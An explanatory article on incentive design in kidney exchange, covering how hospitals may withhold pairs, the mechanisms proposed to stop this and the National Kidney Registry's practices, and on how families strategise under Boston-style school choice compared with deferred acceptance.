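In a simple example, seven pairs are numbered 1 to 7, and each can swap only with the pairs numbered just before and after it, so pair 2 can swap with 1 or 3. North hospital has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and South hospital has pairs 2, 3 and 7. The exchange arranges only two-way swaps. Seven is odd, so at most six patients can get kidneys, and when six do, the pair left out must be 1, 3, 5 or 7.

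| What the hospitals report | Swaps in the exchange | North's total | South's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven pairs; 1 or 5 misses out | Three | 3 | 3 |
| All seven pairs; 3 or 7 misses out | Three | 4 | 2 |
| North hides 5 and 6 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 4 | 2 |
| South hides 2 and 3 | 4 with 5, 6 with 7 | 3 | 3 |

If the exchange leaves out pair 1 or 5, North gets three transplants by reporting all its pairs. But if North hides pairs 5 and 6, the only way to arrange two swaps among the remaining pairs includes both of North's other pairs. North then swaps 5 and 6 internally and ends up with four transplants. If the exchange leaves out pair 3 or 7 instead, South can go from two transplants to three by hiding pairs 2 and 3. So whichever pair is left out, one hospital has a reason to hide pairs. Six patients get kidneys in every row of the table, so in this example hiding only moves a transplant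 from one hospital to the other, which is enough for the proof.

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a hospital cannot gain by hiding pairs. When North hides its two pairs, two swaps are possible among the rest, but North would gain if the mechanism arranged both. The mechanism can therefore arrange only one, which is half of what is possible. This means that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more than half of the maximum without using randomness.

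Random choice helps somewhat. When both hospitals are honest, they can expect at most six transplants between them, so either North expects no more than 3.5 or South expects no more than 2.5. In North's case, the mechanism can arrange both swaps in the reduced pool at most three quarters of the time, for an average of at most 1.75 of the 2 possible swaps, or seven eighths. South's case gives the same limit.

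### The cost of guaranteeing what a hospital could do alone

Individual rationality, the guarantee that a hospital does at least as well as it could alone, is a less demanding requirement than strategy-proofness. If an exchange uses only two-way swaps, it can always meet this requirement without reducing the total number of transplants.

With three-way cycles, promising each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone can halve the total. Suppose a hospital has three pairs that form a cycle with each other, and two of them could each join a separate cycle with two pairs from elsewhere. Those two cycles would produce six transplants, but only two for the hospital. To give the hospital the three it could have arranged alone, the exchange has to choose the internal cycle, and the four patients from elsewhere get no transplant. If cycles can include up to L pairs, in the worst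 case the promise reduces the total to 1/(L − 1) of the maximum.

Real pools rarely look like this. Ashlagi and Roth simulated 16 hospitals with an average of ten pairs each. The largest possible number of transplants averaged 88.8, and keeping the promise to every hospital lowered it to 88.1. When hospitals matched whatever pairs they could internally and submitted only the rest, which the promise is meant to prevent, the total fell to 76.9.

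The guarantee reduces the total number of transplants only slightly, because it covers how many of a hospital's patients get kidneys, not which ones. The exchange has to leave many O–A pairs (type O patients with type A donors) waiting anyway, so it can choose which of them to match so that each hospital gets its guaranteed number.

For very large pools, Ashlagi and Roth prove that the loss is only about 1 percent, as long as no hospital is too big. In their simulations, hospitals with up to 70 pairs were small enough. Most of the loss involves AB patients with type O donors. Such a pair produces the most transplants in a three-way cycle, but its hospital may be able to swap it internally with a pair made up of an O patient and an AB donor. If the exchange honours that swap, the result is two transplants instead of three. The O patient benefits, because an exchange that simply maximised the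 total would never have matched them.

The proof assumes a pool in which most patients are compatible with a reasonable fraction of donors. Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that actual pools contain many highly sensitised patients and far fewer possible exchanges, so the 1 percent figure is better evidence about ordinary patients than about the patients who are hardest to match.

### Mix and Match

In *Mix and Match*, Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2015) keep strategy-proofness and accept fewer transplants. Their mechanism uses only two-way swaps and assigns each hospital to one of two groups by coin flip. It then picks the largest set of swaps in which every hospital gets as many internal swaps as it could arrange alone and no swap joins two different hospitals in the same group.

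Suppose North and South land in opposite groups. South can arrange one internal swap, 2 with 3. North can also arrange one, either 4 with 5 or 5 with 6, and the mechanism picks 4 with 5 because that leaves 6 free to swap with 7. Only pair 1 goes unmatched, so North gets three transplants. If North hides 5 and 6 and swaps them internally, the mechanism still swaps 2 with 3, which leaves pairs 1 and 4 without partners. North then gets only the two transplants from its internal swap, one fewer than if it had hidden nothing.

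The proof depends on the ban on swaps within a group, even though the ban looks wasteful. Without it, hiding pairs can set off changes that pass through two other hospitals and end up benefiting the hospital that hid them.

On average over the coin flips, Mix and Match produces at least half of the maximum in any pool. It did much better in simulations, but often not well enough to justify using it. With ten hospitals of 20 pairs each, it matched 76 patients, against 91 under full reporting and no restrictions. When every hospital matched its own pairs first and submitted the rest, the total was 84. Mix and Match did worse than this selfish behaviour in every simulation with four or more hospitals. Ashlagi and colleagues caution against concluding that strategy-proofness is undesirable with more than two hospitals, because the selfish outcome isn't an equilibrium. At least one hospital could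 do better by changing its behaviour while the others kept to theirs.

The mechanism did beat selfish behaviour when there were only two participants, so it is more promising for merging two exchanges than for a national pool. The researchers also tried allowing swaps within a group. With ten hospitals of 20 pairs each, honest reporting then produced about 96 percent of the maximum. A given hospital could gain by withholding its internal matches in 12 percent of the simulated pools, compared with 51 percent when the exchange just maximised the total. This version isn't strategy-proof, but it might work well enough in practice if hospitals can't predict when withholding will help them.

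### A lottery with extra tickets

Ashlagi and Roth relax strategy-proofness instead. Their "bonus mechanism", which they compare to a frequent flyer programme, responds to a weakness in the individual rationality guarantee. A hospital can hold back an easy-to-match pair, see which of its hard-to-match pairs the exchange matches, and then use the easy pair to match one that was left out.

Suppose a hospital has one A–O pair and two O–A pairs, and the A–O pair could swap with either O–A pair. The rest of the pool has two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs. The exchange can match one O–A pair for each A–O pair.

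If the hospital submits everything, the exchange can match three O–A pairs. Suppose the exchange guarantees a match to one of the hospital's O–A pairs and draws the other two at random from the five O–A pairs that remain. The hospital's second O–A pair then has a 2/5 chance of being matched, so the hospital expects 2.4 transplants in all. If the hospital hides its A–O pair, the exchange matches two of the six O–A pairs. With probability 16/30, exactly one of these belongs to the hospital, which then swaps its other O–A pair internally for three transplants in total. Otherwise the hospital gets two. The average is 2.53, so the hospital expects more transplants if it hides the pair.

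The bonus mechanism changes the lottery by giving each hospital a ticket for every O–A pair it submits, including any that already have a guaranteed place. Our hospital has two of the six tickets even though only one of its pairs still needs a place, so its chance of winning at least one of the two draws rises to 1 − (4/6 × 3/5) = 0.6. Reporting everything now gives it an expected 2.6 transplants, which is more than 2.53.

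Ashlagi and Roth prove that if other hospitals are honest, the most a hospital can gain by hiding pairs shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. They also find no gain from hiding pairs in their simulations. Agarwal and colleagues object that the mechanism treats each match run as a separate event. Pairs arrive and wait over months, so the tickets may not reflect what a pair is worth to the exchange over that time.

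### Credits for each pair

An exchange that runs repeatedly can reward a hospital later for what it submits today. In *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism* (Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues, 2015), every hospital has a credit balance. If a hospital receives k pairs in an average period and submits s pairs in this one, its balance changes by

4k(s − k).

A hospital that averages five pairs gains 40 credits when it submits seven and loses 20 when it submits four. Hiding one pair always leaves the hospital with 20 fewer credits.

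The software then finds the largest possible number of transplants. Several sets of exchanges often reach that number, and the software uses credits only to choose among them. It goes through the hospitals in random order. If a hospital's balance is zero or more, it gets the option with the most transplants for its own patients and loses a credit for each one above the minimum. If its balance is negative, it gets the option with the fewest and earns credits at the same rate.

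We can see why honesty benefits a hospital by comparing two versions of it, one of which has hidden a pair. Hospitals in the model never receive more than 2k pairs in a period, and hiding one can gain at most 2k − 1 transplants. The honest version, however, has 4k more credits. Whenever it has a good balance and the other version has a bad one, it gets more transplants and spends credits, while the other gets fewer and earns credits. Each extra transplant closes the gap by two credits, so by the time the balances are equal, the honest version has gained 2k transplants, at least one more than it gave up by not hiding the pair.

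The impossibility result concerns a single run, so this mechanism doesn't contradict it. A hospital can still do worse in a given period than it would alone, and the credits make up for it only over the long run. The mechanism assumes that the exchange knows how many pairs each hospital should expect and that a pair leaves for good if it doesn't match immediately. The second assumption doesn't suit hard-to-match patients, who may wait for months, and Hajaj and colleagues say that relaxing it "does not seem straightforward".

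Another drawback of the credits, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, is that every pair earns the same amount. A hospital would get as much for an O–A pair that adds nothing to the pool as for an A–O pair that adds two transplants.

### Points equal to marginal product

Agarwal and colleagues propose to pay for each pair or donor according to its marginal product. Let f(q) be the number of transplants that an exchange can perform with a pool q, and let pᵢ be the reward for a submission of type i, measured in transplants. Their first theorem says that the rewards which serve hospitals best satisfy

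pᵢ = ∂f/∂qᵢ − Aᵢ(q).

The first term on the right is the marginal product. The second is an adjustment that stops the exchange from promising more transplants than it can perform. If doubling the pool exactly doubles the number of transplants, the adjustment is zero. The National Kidney Registry (NKR) is close to this case, so its average adjustment would be about 0.0002 transplants per submission.

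In the invented pool from the previous section, the 10 A–O pairs earn two points each, the 6 A–A and 8 O–O pairs earn one each, and the 30 O–A pairs earn none. The points total 34, which is also the number of transplants the pool can produce.

The exchange would add points to a hospital's balance when it submits a pair and subtract one point whenever one of its patients gets a transplant. The software would look for the best set of exchanges that keeps every balance above some minimum. The table below shows the choice for a hospital with two A–O pairs. The last column uses the previous section's hypothetical loss of 0.2 transplants per submission.

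| Arrangement | Value of the two pairs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap them internally | 2 | 2 |
| Submit them under the rules Agarwal and colleagues studied | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Submit them for points, using estimates for the NKR | 2 × 1.34 = 2.68 | 2.28 |
| Submit them for points, using the simple blood-type model | 4 | 3.6 |

The hospital would use its surplus points for its own O–A patients. The exchange can't match all O–A patients, so it can move transplants from one hospital to another without reducing the total.

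But a patient's chances then depend on which other pairs the hospital has. An O–A pair with low sensitisation would earn about 0.05 points, whereas under the existing rules it had a 0.36 chance of a match. A small hospital with only such pairs would earn almost nothing, and its patients could wait longer than equally sick patients at a hospital with many A–O pairs. The theorem is about transplants and hospitals' costs, so unequal waits do not affect its conclusion.

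Points also can't fully correct for hospitals that care more about fees and paperwork than society would want, because there are often too few transplants to provide the rewards needed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest reimbursing hospitals' costs as well, or requiring hospitals to take part. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a simple legal requirement would work, because a hospital could register all its pairs and then set the acceptable travel distance to zero, so that only internal matches qualify. They think a rule of "participate fully or not at all" might do better, and that a single exchange could impose it as a condition of joining.

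Some of the most valuable pairs, such as a type A patient with a compatible type O donor, don't need an exchange. Sönmez, Ünver and the economist Bumin Yenmez have proposed encouraging such patients to join by giving them higher priority for a deceased donor's kidney if their transplant later fails. The exchange would give up nothing, but each time a patient used the priority, someone else on the deceased-donor list would wait longer.

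### Same-hospital points in the pilot programme

UNOS's federal pilot programme considered a much simpler incentive, which was to raise the bonus for matches within a hospital. It already gave 75 priority points to a match between a donor and a patient at the same hospital, compared with 125 for a highly sensitised patient. A larger bonus would reassure hospitals that if they submitted pairs they could match themselves, the software would probably match those pairs with each other.

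Stewart, Leishman and colleagues (2013) tested this on past data in *Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm*. They reran the software on 15 match runs from May 2011 to May 2012 with a same-hospital bonus of 0, 75, 200 or 9,999,999 points. The largest bonus forced the software to choose same-hospital matches wherever it could. As the bonus rose, the total number of matches fell from 200 to 182, while the share within one hospital grew from 4.5 to 19.2 percent. Most of the new same-hospital matches were links in chains that altruistic donors had started. The share of matches that went to patients with a sensitisation score of 96 or more fell from 14.5 to 11 percent.

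These figures show the matches lost because of the incentive, but not its benefit. The re-run used the pools that hospitals had submitted, and in that year no hospital had entered pairs it could have matched itself. Stewart and colleagues hoped that a larger bonus would bring in such pairs and raise the total, but re-running old data can't test that. The extra pairs would have to produce enough matches to make up for those lost. The bonus also wouldn't guarantee a hospital the swaps it could do alone, since the points only influence which swaps are chosen.

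### What the National Kidney Registry does

For years the large American exchanges explicitly rewarded hospitals only for submitting altruistic donors. A hospital that submitted one would get a kidney for one of its patients who had no donor. Agarwal and colleagues report that the NKR began experimenting with a more complex system after 2014 to attract easy-to-match pairs, though as far as they knew, the system wasn't based on marginal products.

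*How one father created an organ empire*, a *New York Times* investigation by Ivory, Ashford and Gebeloff (2025), draws on business records and interviews with more than 100 people in transplant medicine. It reports that the registry gives about 500 "end-chain" kidneys a year, which come from donors who match nobody in its pool, to the hospitals that contribute most to the network, and that each hospital chooses the recipients.

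The registry also offers some hospitals "all-in" contracts, which waive subscription fees if they submit all their incompatible pairs and altruistic donors. This resembles the full-participation rule that Ashlagi and Roth had suggested. The waiver is valuable because annual fees for some hospitals have risen from about $2,500 in 2011 to about $30,000. Other charges can exceed $60,000 per transplant.

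The University of Colorado Hospital Authority and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had received more kidneys from the registry than they had contributed. When they tried to change their contracts with it, they faced a charge of $1,000 a month for each kidney owed, with no end date. At that rate, owing one kidney for ten years would cost $120,000, about as much as a hospital's revenue from a transplant. Both hospitals sued, arguing that the charge broke the law against profiting from organs. They settled on undisclosed terms, so the courts never ruled on that argument, and both still work with the registry.

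Garet Hil, the registry's founder, told the *Times* that the charges weren't meant to raise revenue and that they protect patients' access to transplants and the integrity of the network. This has some logic, because any scheme that lets hospitals receive kidneys before contributing them needs a way to stop them from receiving more than they contribute and then leaving. The points system that Agarwal and colleagues propose would withhold further matches from a hospital whose balance fell too low, while the registry's contracts charge hospitals money.

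### Patients elsewhere, public control and voucher donors

About 40 percent of American transplant centres work with the NKR. Patients at other centres can't receive an end-chain kidney, however long they have waited, and some doctors told the *Times* that this is unfair. Adam Bingaman, a surgeon at Emory University, which subscribes to the registry, said that a gift to a stranger "should be a national resource". Hil replied that the policy motivates transplant centres "for the greater good", and that the registry's medical board oversees it.

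Five hundred kidneys a year is about one for every 13 living-donor transplants in the country. Whether the policy takes kidneys away from patients elsewhere depends on how many of these donors would have come forward without it. The *Times* found that living kidney donation nationwide has stayed roughly flat since the registry began in 2007. Hil said it would otherwise have fallen, because donation has grown at subscribing hospitals and declined at the rest. But the same pattern would appear if donors had moved from one group of hospitals to the other. Some doctors also noted that several subscribers were already thriving or had hired surgeons known for this work. The national total is also a poor test of the incentive, which could succeed by drawing existing pairs into the shared pool without creating new donors.

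Control over the kidneys has become more private. A public algorithm ranks patients for deceased donors' kidneys, but few federal rules cover living donors, and the registry has broad discretion over the end-chain kidneys. The registry was a charity until 2023, when it sold its commercial operations to a company owned by Hil for $2.6 million. From 2012 to 2023, the charity paid another of Hil's companies at least $39 million. Hil said that the payments were fair and fully disclosed, that two independent firms had determined the sale price, and that the registry might not have succeeded without the incentives of a for-profit business. Connecticut's attorney general declined to investigate a donor's complaint.

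The rewards aren't to blame for all of this, since a public body could also hand out end-chain kidneys and keep accounts of who owes what. The government's own programme has remained tiny, which doctors attributed to red tape. Sommer Gentry, a mathematician who has done research with the registry, praised the registry's achievements and said that it "beat everybody". In *NKR in the NYT* (2025), Alvin Roth points out that the article leaves out the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a smaller non-profit exchange. Roth often works with its founder, Mike Rees, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the alliance shows that private ownership isn't the only alternative to a government programme. The rewards and contracts do, however, make it harder for hospitals to take their pairs elsewhere if they dislike how the registry uses its discretion.

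The registry's vouchers reverse the usual order of a chain by letting a donor give before the patient has a match. The pool gains a kidney at once and the donor can't back out later, but the patient bears the risk that no match will come.

That risk is greatest for highly sensitised patients. According to Ivory and colleagues, the registry's quarterly reports since 2022 show dozens of these patients on dialysis and still waiting a year or more after their donor's surgery. At least three had waited more than four years, and one had waited seven. Doctors knew of patients who died or became too sick before they could use their vouchers. Jasmine Rickey, a highly sensitised patient in Colorado, was still waiting about two years after her mother donated. She told the *Times* she wished they had insisted on finding a match first.

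Hil said that the registry matched 35 very highly sensitised patients in 2025 and that its software finds matches for them better than the deceased-donor system does. Hil also said that donors can name other relatives to receive a backup voucher. That may help the family, but it does nothing for the patient the donor meant to save. The published waiting times don't establish that vouchers made anyone wait longer, because they aren't compared with those of similar patients whose donors held back. But only a donor who has held back can still give a kidney if a better option turns up. Miklos Molnar, who directs the kidney transplant programme at the University of Utah, which works with the registry, advises these patients against using a voucher.

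## How families game their school rankings, and who loses

Families game a school choice system by changing the order in which they list schools, much as hospitals game a kidney exchange by holding pairs back. The Boston mechanism gives seats away permanently in each round, so a family's first choice matters most. A family that lists an unattainable school first may also lose its second choice, because that school may have filled its seats in the first round.

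### Ana, Ben and Cal

In an invented example, schools X, Y and Z have one seat each.

| Student | True ranking, best first | School | Priority order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | X | Ana, Ben, Cal |
| Ben | X, Y, Z | Y | Ben, Cal, Ana |
| Cal | Y, X, Z | Z | Any order |

Suppose all three submit honest lists under the Boston mechanism. Ana and Ben both apply to X in the first round, and X admits Ana. Cal is the only applicant to Y and gets the seat. Ben applies to Y in the second round and has the highest priority there, but the seat is already gone, so Ben ends up at Z.

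If Ben ranks Y first instead, Y has two applicants in the first round and admits Ben. Cal then finds X full and goes to Z. By misreporting, Ben moves from a third choice to a second, and Cal drops from a first choice to a third.

Under deferred acceptance, Ben can rank the schools honestly and still get Y. X holds Ana and rejects Ben, who then applies to Y. Y was holding Cal only provisionally, so it can drop Cal for Ben. Cal then applies to X, loses to Ana and goes to Z.

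Under deferred acceptance, Ben's family doesn't need to predict anything to get this assignment. Ben got the same assignment under the Boston mechanism by misreporting, but his family had to predict that Ana would apply to X. If Ana had moved away, Ben would have missed out on a seat at X by ranking Y first.

### Why honest families lose their priority

In 2008 the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed the Boston mechanism when some families are honest and others are strategic. Honest families always submit their true ranking, while strategic families submit whichever list gets them the best result, given what everyone else submits. Pathak and Sönmez studied the equilibria, where no strategic family could do better by changing only its own list.

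Their theorem describes these equilibria with an adjusted priority order for each school. The top group contains all the strategic students and the honest students who rank the school first. The next group contains the honest students who rank it second, followed by those who rank it third, and so on. Within each group, students keep their official order. The equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the assignments that are stable under these adjusted priorities.

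Suppose Ben's family is honest and the other two are strategic. Y's official order is Ben, Cal, Ana. Ben ranks Y second, so the adjusted order is Cal, Ana, Ben. The only stable assignment sends Ana to X, Cal to Y and Ben to Z. Ben loses his top priority at Y because his family doesn't rank Y first. A strategic family never loses its priority this way because it can rank any school first. If it had high enough priority at a school it preferred to its assigned school, it would have ranked that school first and gotten in.

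Cal's family gets Y under the Boston mechanism and would get only Z under deferred acceptance, so it has a reason to oppose reform. It also has a reason not to explain the rules to Ben's family. Pathak and Sönmez prove more generally that, in the equilibrium best for strategic students, those students do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance and never gain when an honest family becomes strategic. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-District School Choice*, suggest that this could explain why well-informed parent groups might not share what they know with outsiders.

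If every family were strategic, none would have a reason to oppose the reform. Every equilibrium would be stable under the official priorities, and deferred acceptance gives each student the best school they could get in any stable assignment.

The theorem doesn't imply that every honest family loses. Cal truly ranks Y first, so Cal would submit the same list whether honest or strategic, and would gain from Ben's honesty either way. Honest families lose priority at schools they rank second or lower, but at their first choice they gain priority over other honest families who rank it lower.

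### Boston's records

Some Boston parents knew how the rule worked. The West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, met regularly before the application deadline. In minutes from October 2003, the group advised parents who put a popular school first to "find a school that is less popular for a 'safe' second choice". The district similarly told parents in its own school guide to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice".

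When economists first met the district's staff, some doubted that parents misreported their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

A district's records contain only the submitted lists, so researchers can't tell whether a family that ranks a less popular school first truly prefers it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for a list that is a mistake whatever the family prefers. They call a school overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so nobody who ranks it second can get in. A family that ranks two overdemanded schools at the top has wasted its second choice, and other families may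 have filled its third-choice school by the time that choice is considered.

Many parents seem to have understood this. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy, another popular elementary school, had 112 seats, and 187 students ranked it first but only 35 ranked it second. The drop from first to second choices was much smaller at the other schools in their zones.

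The drop was also smaller at overdemanded schools that took students from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and was the first choice of 618 students, so none of the 536 who ranked it second could get in through that choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents applying to citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 (19 percent) ranked overdemanded schools first and second. The algorithm left 782 of them without a place at any school on their list. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the wasted second choice, 63 of the 782 got a school on their list, including 46 who were applying to high school.

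Sixty-three is a small number, and the rerun was imperfect because the researchers' version of the algorithm failed to reproduce 6 to 8 percent of actual assignments. But the figure covers only one kind of mistake. If the same 782 students had dropped their first choice instead, 308 would have gotten a listed school. We can't call all 308 cases mistakes, since some of those families may have knowingly gambled on a school they loved.

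The records therefore show that some families avoided the trap and others fell into it, but not how much harm the mechanism did overall. They also don't show that the families who fell into it were honest in the theorem's sense, since some may have tried to be strategic without knowing which schools were popular.

### Website logins in Wake County

The theorem predicts that strategic families will do better than honest ones. Testing this requires telling the two groups apart. To do so, Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018), in *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, used login records from Wake County, North Carolina, one of the largest school districts in the United States.

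Families there had two weeks in early 2014 to rank up to three magnet schools, which are specialised public schools that students apply to, and could change their list as often as they liked. At each visit, the application website showed how many students had ranked each school first. Strategic families had a reason to come back and check the competition, but honest families needed only one visit, so the researchers classified families who logged in once as honest and the other 63.4 percent as strategic.

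Strategic students were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get a place at one of the schools they listed, mostly because they avoided overdemanded schools. Those who got a place were less likely to be at a very popular school, so their higher chance of a place does not necessarily mean they got a better result. An honest family that missed out on a school it loved may have taken a worse gamble than a strategic family that settled for a less popular one, or it may have valued the popular school enough to make the risk worthwhile.

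Logins are an imperfect measure of strategy, since a parent might return only to correct an error, or might log in just once, on the last day, and respond to the numbers. Dur and colleagues tried several other definitions in a supplemental appendix. Excluding students whose only login came in the last two days made the effect slightly stronger. Families with more than four visits had an advantage of 13.9 points, but those with exactly four had almost none, so the advantage didn't rise steadily with each visit.

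The best evidence that return visits were strategic comes from families who changed their first choice during the two weeks. They tended to move away from the most oversubscribed schools, though also from the least popular ones. Their true preferences could also have changed in that time, but there is no obvious reason why so many would have turned against the most oversubscribed schools.

### Cautious parents in Beijing

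Thomas Payzant, Boston's superintendent, argued that the need to strategise favoured families with the time, resources and knowledge to do the research. The economist Yinghua He tested this idea in *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (2012), with data on 914 students in a Beijing neighbourhood that used a version of the Boston mechanism in 1999. The students could apply to four middle schools. The best had the highest exam results in the district but only 63 seats, while the weakest had 360 seats and ranked last among the district's 28 public schools. No student had priority at any school, and lottery numbers decided who got into an oversubscribed one.

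The records contained the lists families submitted but not their true preferences, so He had to infer the preferences with a statistical model that uses family background, test scores and the distance to each school. The model assumes only that parents understood basic facts about the rules, such as that moving a school up the list can't reduce the chance of getting in, so it allows for parents who misjudged their chances. He could then compare each family's list with the list that would have served it best.

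Parents were too cautious, avoiding ranking the best school first more often than they should have. Richer and more educated parents did slightly better, but the study found no evidence that they were better at strategising. Poorer parents reported paying more attention to the uncertainty, but this didn't make them less cautious.

A later version of the study, He (2015), estimates how a switch to deferred acceptance would affect an honest parent in the neighbourhood. If other parents behaved as they did in the data, the honest parent would lose, on average, the equivalent of living 8 percent further from school. Such a parent would have a 55 percent chance of being worse off and a 27 percent chance of being better off. One likely reason is that a parent who ranks the best school first faces less competition when other parents avoid it out of caution.

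The result changes if the other parents are all either honest or perfectly strategic, and none are overcautious. Honest parents then gain on average from switching to deferred acceptance as long as fewer than 80 percent of parents are honest, although slightly more of them still lose than gain. Strategic parents always lose more from the switch than honest parents do.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the model. In the 2012 version, the estimated loss from switching was equivalent to tripling the distance to school, assuming parents behaved as they did in the data. The finding that parents were overcautious appears in both versions and is more reliable.

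### Families with a fallback

A family's willingness to gamble on a popular school also depends on what happens if it loses. Suppose two families both love the same popular school and have the same chance of getting in. If rejected, one can pay for a private school, while the other would have to accept whatever public school is left. The first family's list looks honest, but it has an advantage because its fallback lets it risk ranking the popular school first.

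Akbarpour, Kapor and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized School Choice with Unequal Outside Options*, compared students with and without an outside option in New Haven, Connecticut, before and after the city switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, students with an outside option were more likely to list popular, highly rated schools. The gap disappeared after the switch, which suggests that it came from the risk of rejection rather than different tastes.

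The same pattern seems to appear elsewhere. About 20 percent of the Beijing students skipped the mechanism altogether, and their parents' average income was about 23 percent higher than that of students who submitted full lists. In Wake County, strategic families who didn't get a magnet place were 4.7 percentage points more likely than honest ones to leave the school system. Dividing families into the informed and the uninformed therefore misses part of the inequality, because a poor family may understand the rules perfectly and still have to rank schools cautiously.

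Families can also understand the rules but misjudge their chances. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families in a system that rewarded strategic rankings. The families were often wrong about their chances of admission, and their beliefs about those chances predicted which schools they listed.

### What the Boston mechanism does better

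The Boston mechanism's one real advantage is that it lets families express how strongly they prefer a school. In another invented example, three students all rank schools A, B and C in that order. Each school has one seat, and a lottery breaks all ties. Two students care mainly about A and value the schools at 10, 2 and 0. The third likes B almost as much as A and values them at 10, 9 and 0.

Under deferred acceptance, all three students submit the same list and have an equal chance at each seat. The first two can each expect a value of (10 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4, and the third can expect (10 + 9 + 0)/3, or about 6.3. Under the Boston mechanism, the third student can rank B first and be certain to get it, for a value of 9. The other two then each have an even chance at A, for an expected value of 5. All three students are better off because the one who gives up a first choice is the one who loses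 least by doing so.

*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) credits this argument to Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, who also showed that honest students can benefit when strategic students avoid popular schools. The argument works best when nobody has priority. If some students are guaranteed a seat at a good school because they live nearby, they can safely try for a better one, so their choice no longer indicates how much they want it.

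Babaioff and colleagues show in *Playing on a Level Field* that honest students can do better than strategic ones. Pathak and Sönmez's theorem assumes that each school ranks all its applicants in a strict order, but most districts break ties by lottery. One example in the paper has two honest students, two strategic students, and two schools with one seat each. The better school is worth 4 and the other 3.

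The honest students always apply to the better school, where a seat is worth 4. If a strategic student joined them, a one-in-three chance at that seat would be worth about 1.33. An even chance at the other school's seat, which is worth 3, is worth 1.5, so both strategic students apply there. Each honest student then has an even chance at the better school, worth 2. Under deferred acceptance, each of the four students would have a one-in-four chance at each seat, worth 1.75 in total. Here the honest students gain from the Boston mechanism and the strategic students lose.

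The honest students benefit because they are sure to apply to the better school, which drives others away. This works only if other families expect them to be honest, so Babaioff and colleagues think of the result as applying to recognisable groups, such as families from a certain neighbourhood, rather than to a single unknown family. They prove that in large random markets with lotteries, a constant share of honest students prefer the Boston mechanism and another constant share prefer deferred acceptance. The same is true of strategic students.

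Field studies have also produced different results. According to Babaioff and colleagues, research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona found that honest and strategic students did better under the Boston mechanism than they would have under deferred acceptance, and that strategic students gained more. In Amsterdam, students did better under deferred acceptance.

Some of this disagreement comes from combining two questions. One is whether honest families would be better off under deferred acceptance, which seems to vary from place to place. The other is whether strategic families gain more from the Boston mechanism than honest ones do. Results from Cambridge, Barcelona and Beijing all suggest that they do, though the theory allows exceptions. A district might reasonably object to that advantage even if the average honest family gained a little.

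### When families can choose their district

Families can sometimes move or use a false address to choose which district they apply in. Gonczarowski and colleagues cite a 2005 estimate that between 7.8 and 12 percent of high school students in Berkeley, California, lived elsewhere and attended unofficially. They also show that several of Pathak and Sönmez's conclusions can reverse once there are two districts.

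In one of their examples, a district has schools P and Q with one seat each, and the district next door has school R. The student names here are invented.

| Student | Type | True ranking | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | Honest | P, Q | Highest at Q, below Eli at P |
| Eli | Strategic | Q, P | Highest at P, lowest at Q |
| Fay | Strategic, can apply in either district | Q, R | Between Dee and Eli at Q |

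Under the Boston mechanism, Dee ranks P first, so Dee's high priority at Q doesn't count against students who rank Q first. Fay sees this, ranks Q first and takes the seat. Eli would lose to Fay at Q, so Eli ranks P first and beats Dee there, which leaves Dee without a seat.

Under deferred acceptance, Fay can't keep a seat at Q. If Fay applied, Q would reject Eli, who would go to P and displace Dee. Dee would then go to Q and displace Fay. Fay therefore goes to R in the other district, which leaves Q for Eli and P for Dee. Eli is strategic but prefers deferred acceptance, so the one-district theorem doesn't hold here.

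The researchers also show that a strategic student can gain when an honest student becomes strategic. An honest student may take a seat in one district because an honest ranking would not win them a seat in the other. If that student starts to strategise and moves to the other district, the first seat opens up for a student who was already strategic. In large random markets where at least one district uses the Boston mechanism, a constant share of strategic students would benefit in this way.

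Strategic students who prefer deferred acceptance, like Eli, may be rare. The proof guarantees only that their expected number doesn't shrink to zero as the market grows. Gonczarowski and colleagues say they don't mean to advocate the Boston mechanism, and Eli's case gives no reason to. Dee still does better under deferred acceptance, and Eli's preference for it weakens the prediction that strategic families will resist reform.

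### Why Boston changed its rule

Boston's staff first invited the economists in October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* story about the mechanism's flaws, and asked them for evidence from the city's own records. The analysis helped convince the staff. In May 2005, Payzant told the School Committee that the most compelling reason to change was that families could list their true choices without hurting their chances of a place. Payzant also argued that a strategy-proof algorithm would "level the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategised badly or not at all. Officials also expected to be able to give parents simple advice and to learn from the lists which schools families really wanted.

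Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also checked what would happen if families kept submitting the same lists after the switch to deferred acceptance. At the elementary level, 73.7 percent of students would get their stated first choice, compared with 77.9 percent under the Boston mechanism. About the same number would get one of their top three choices. The switch would therefore do little harm even if families took years to stop strategising.

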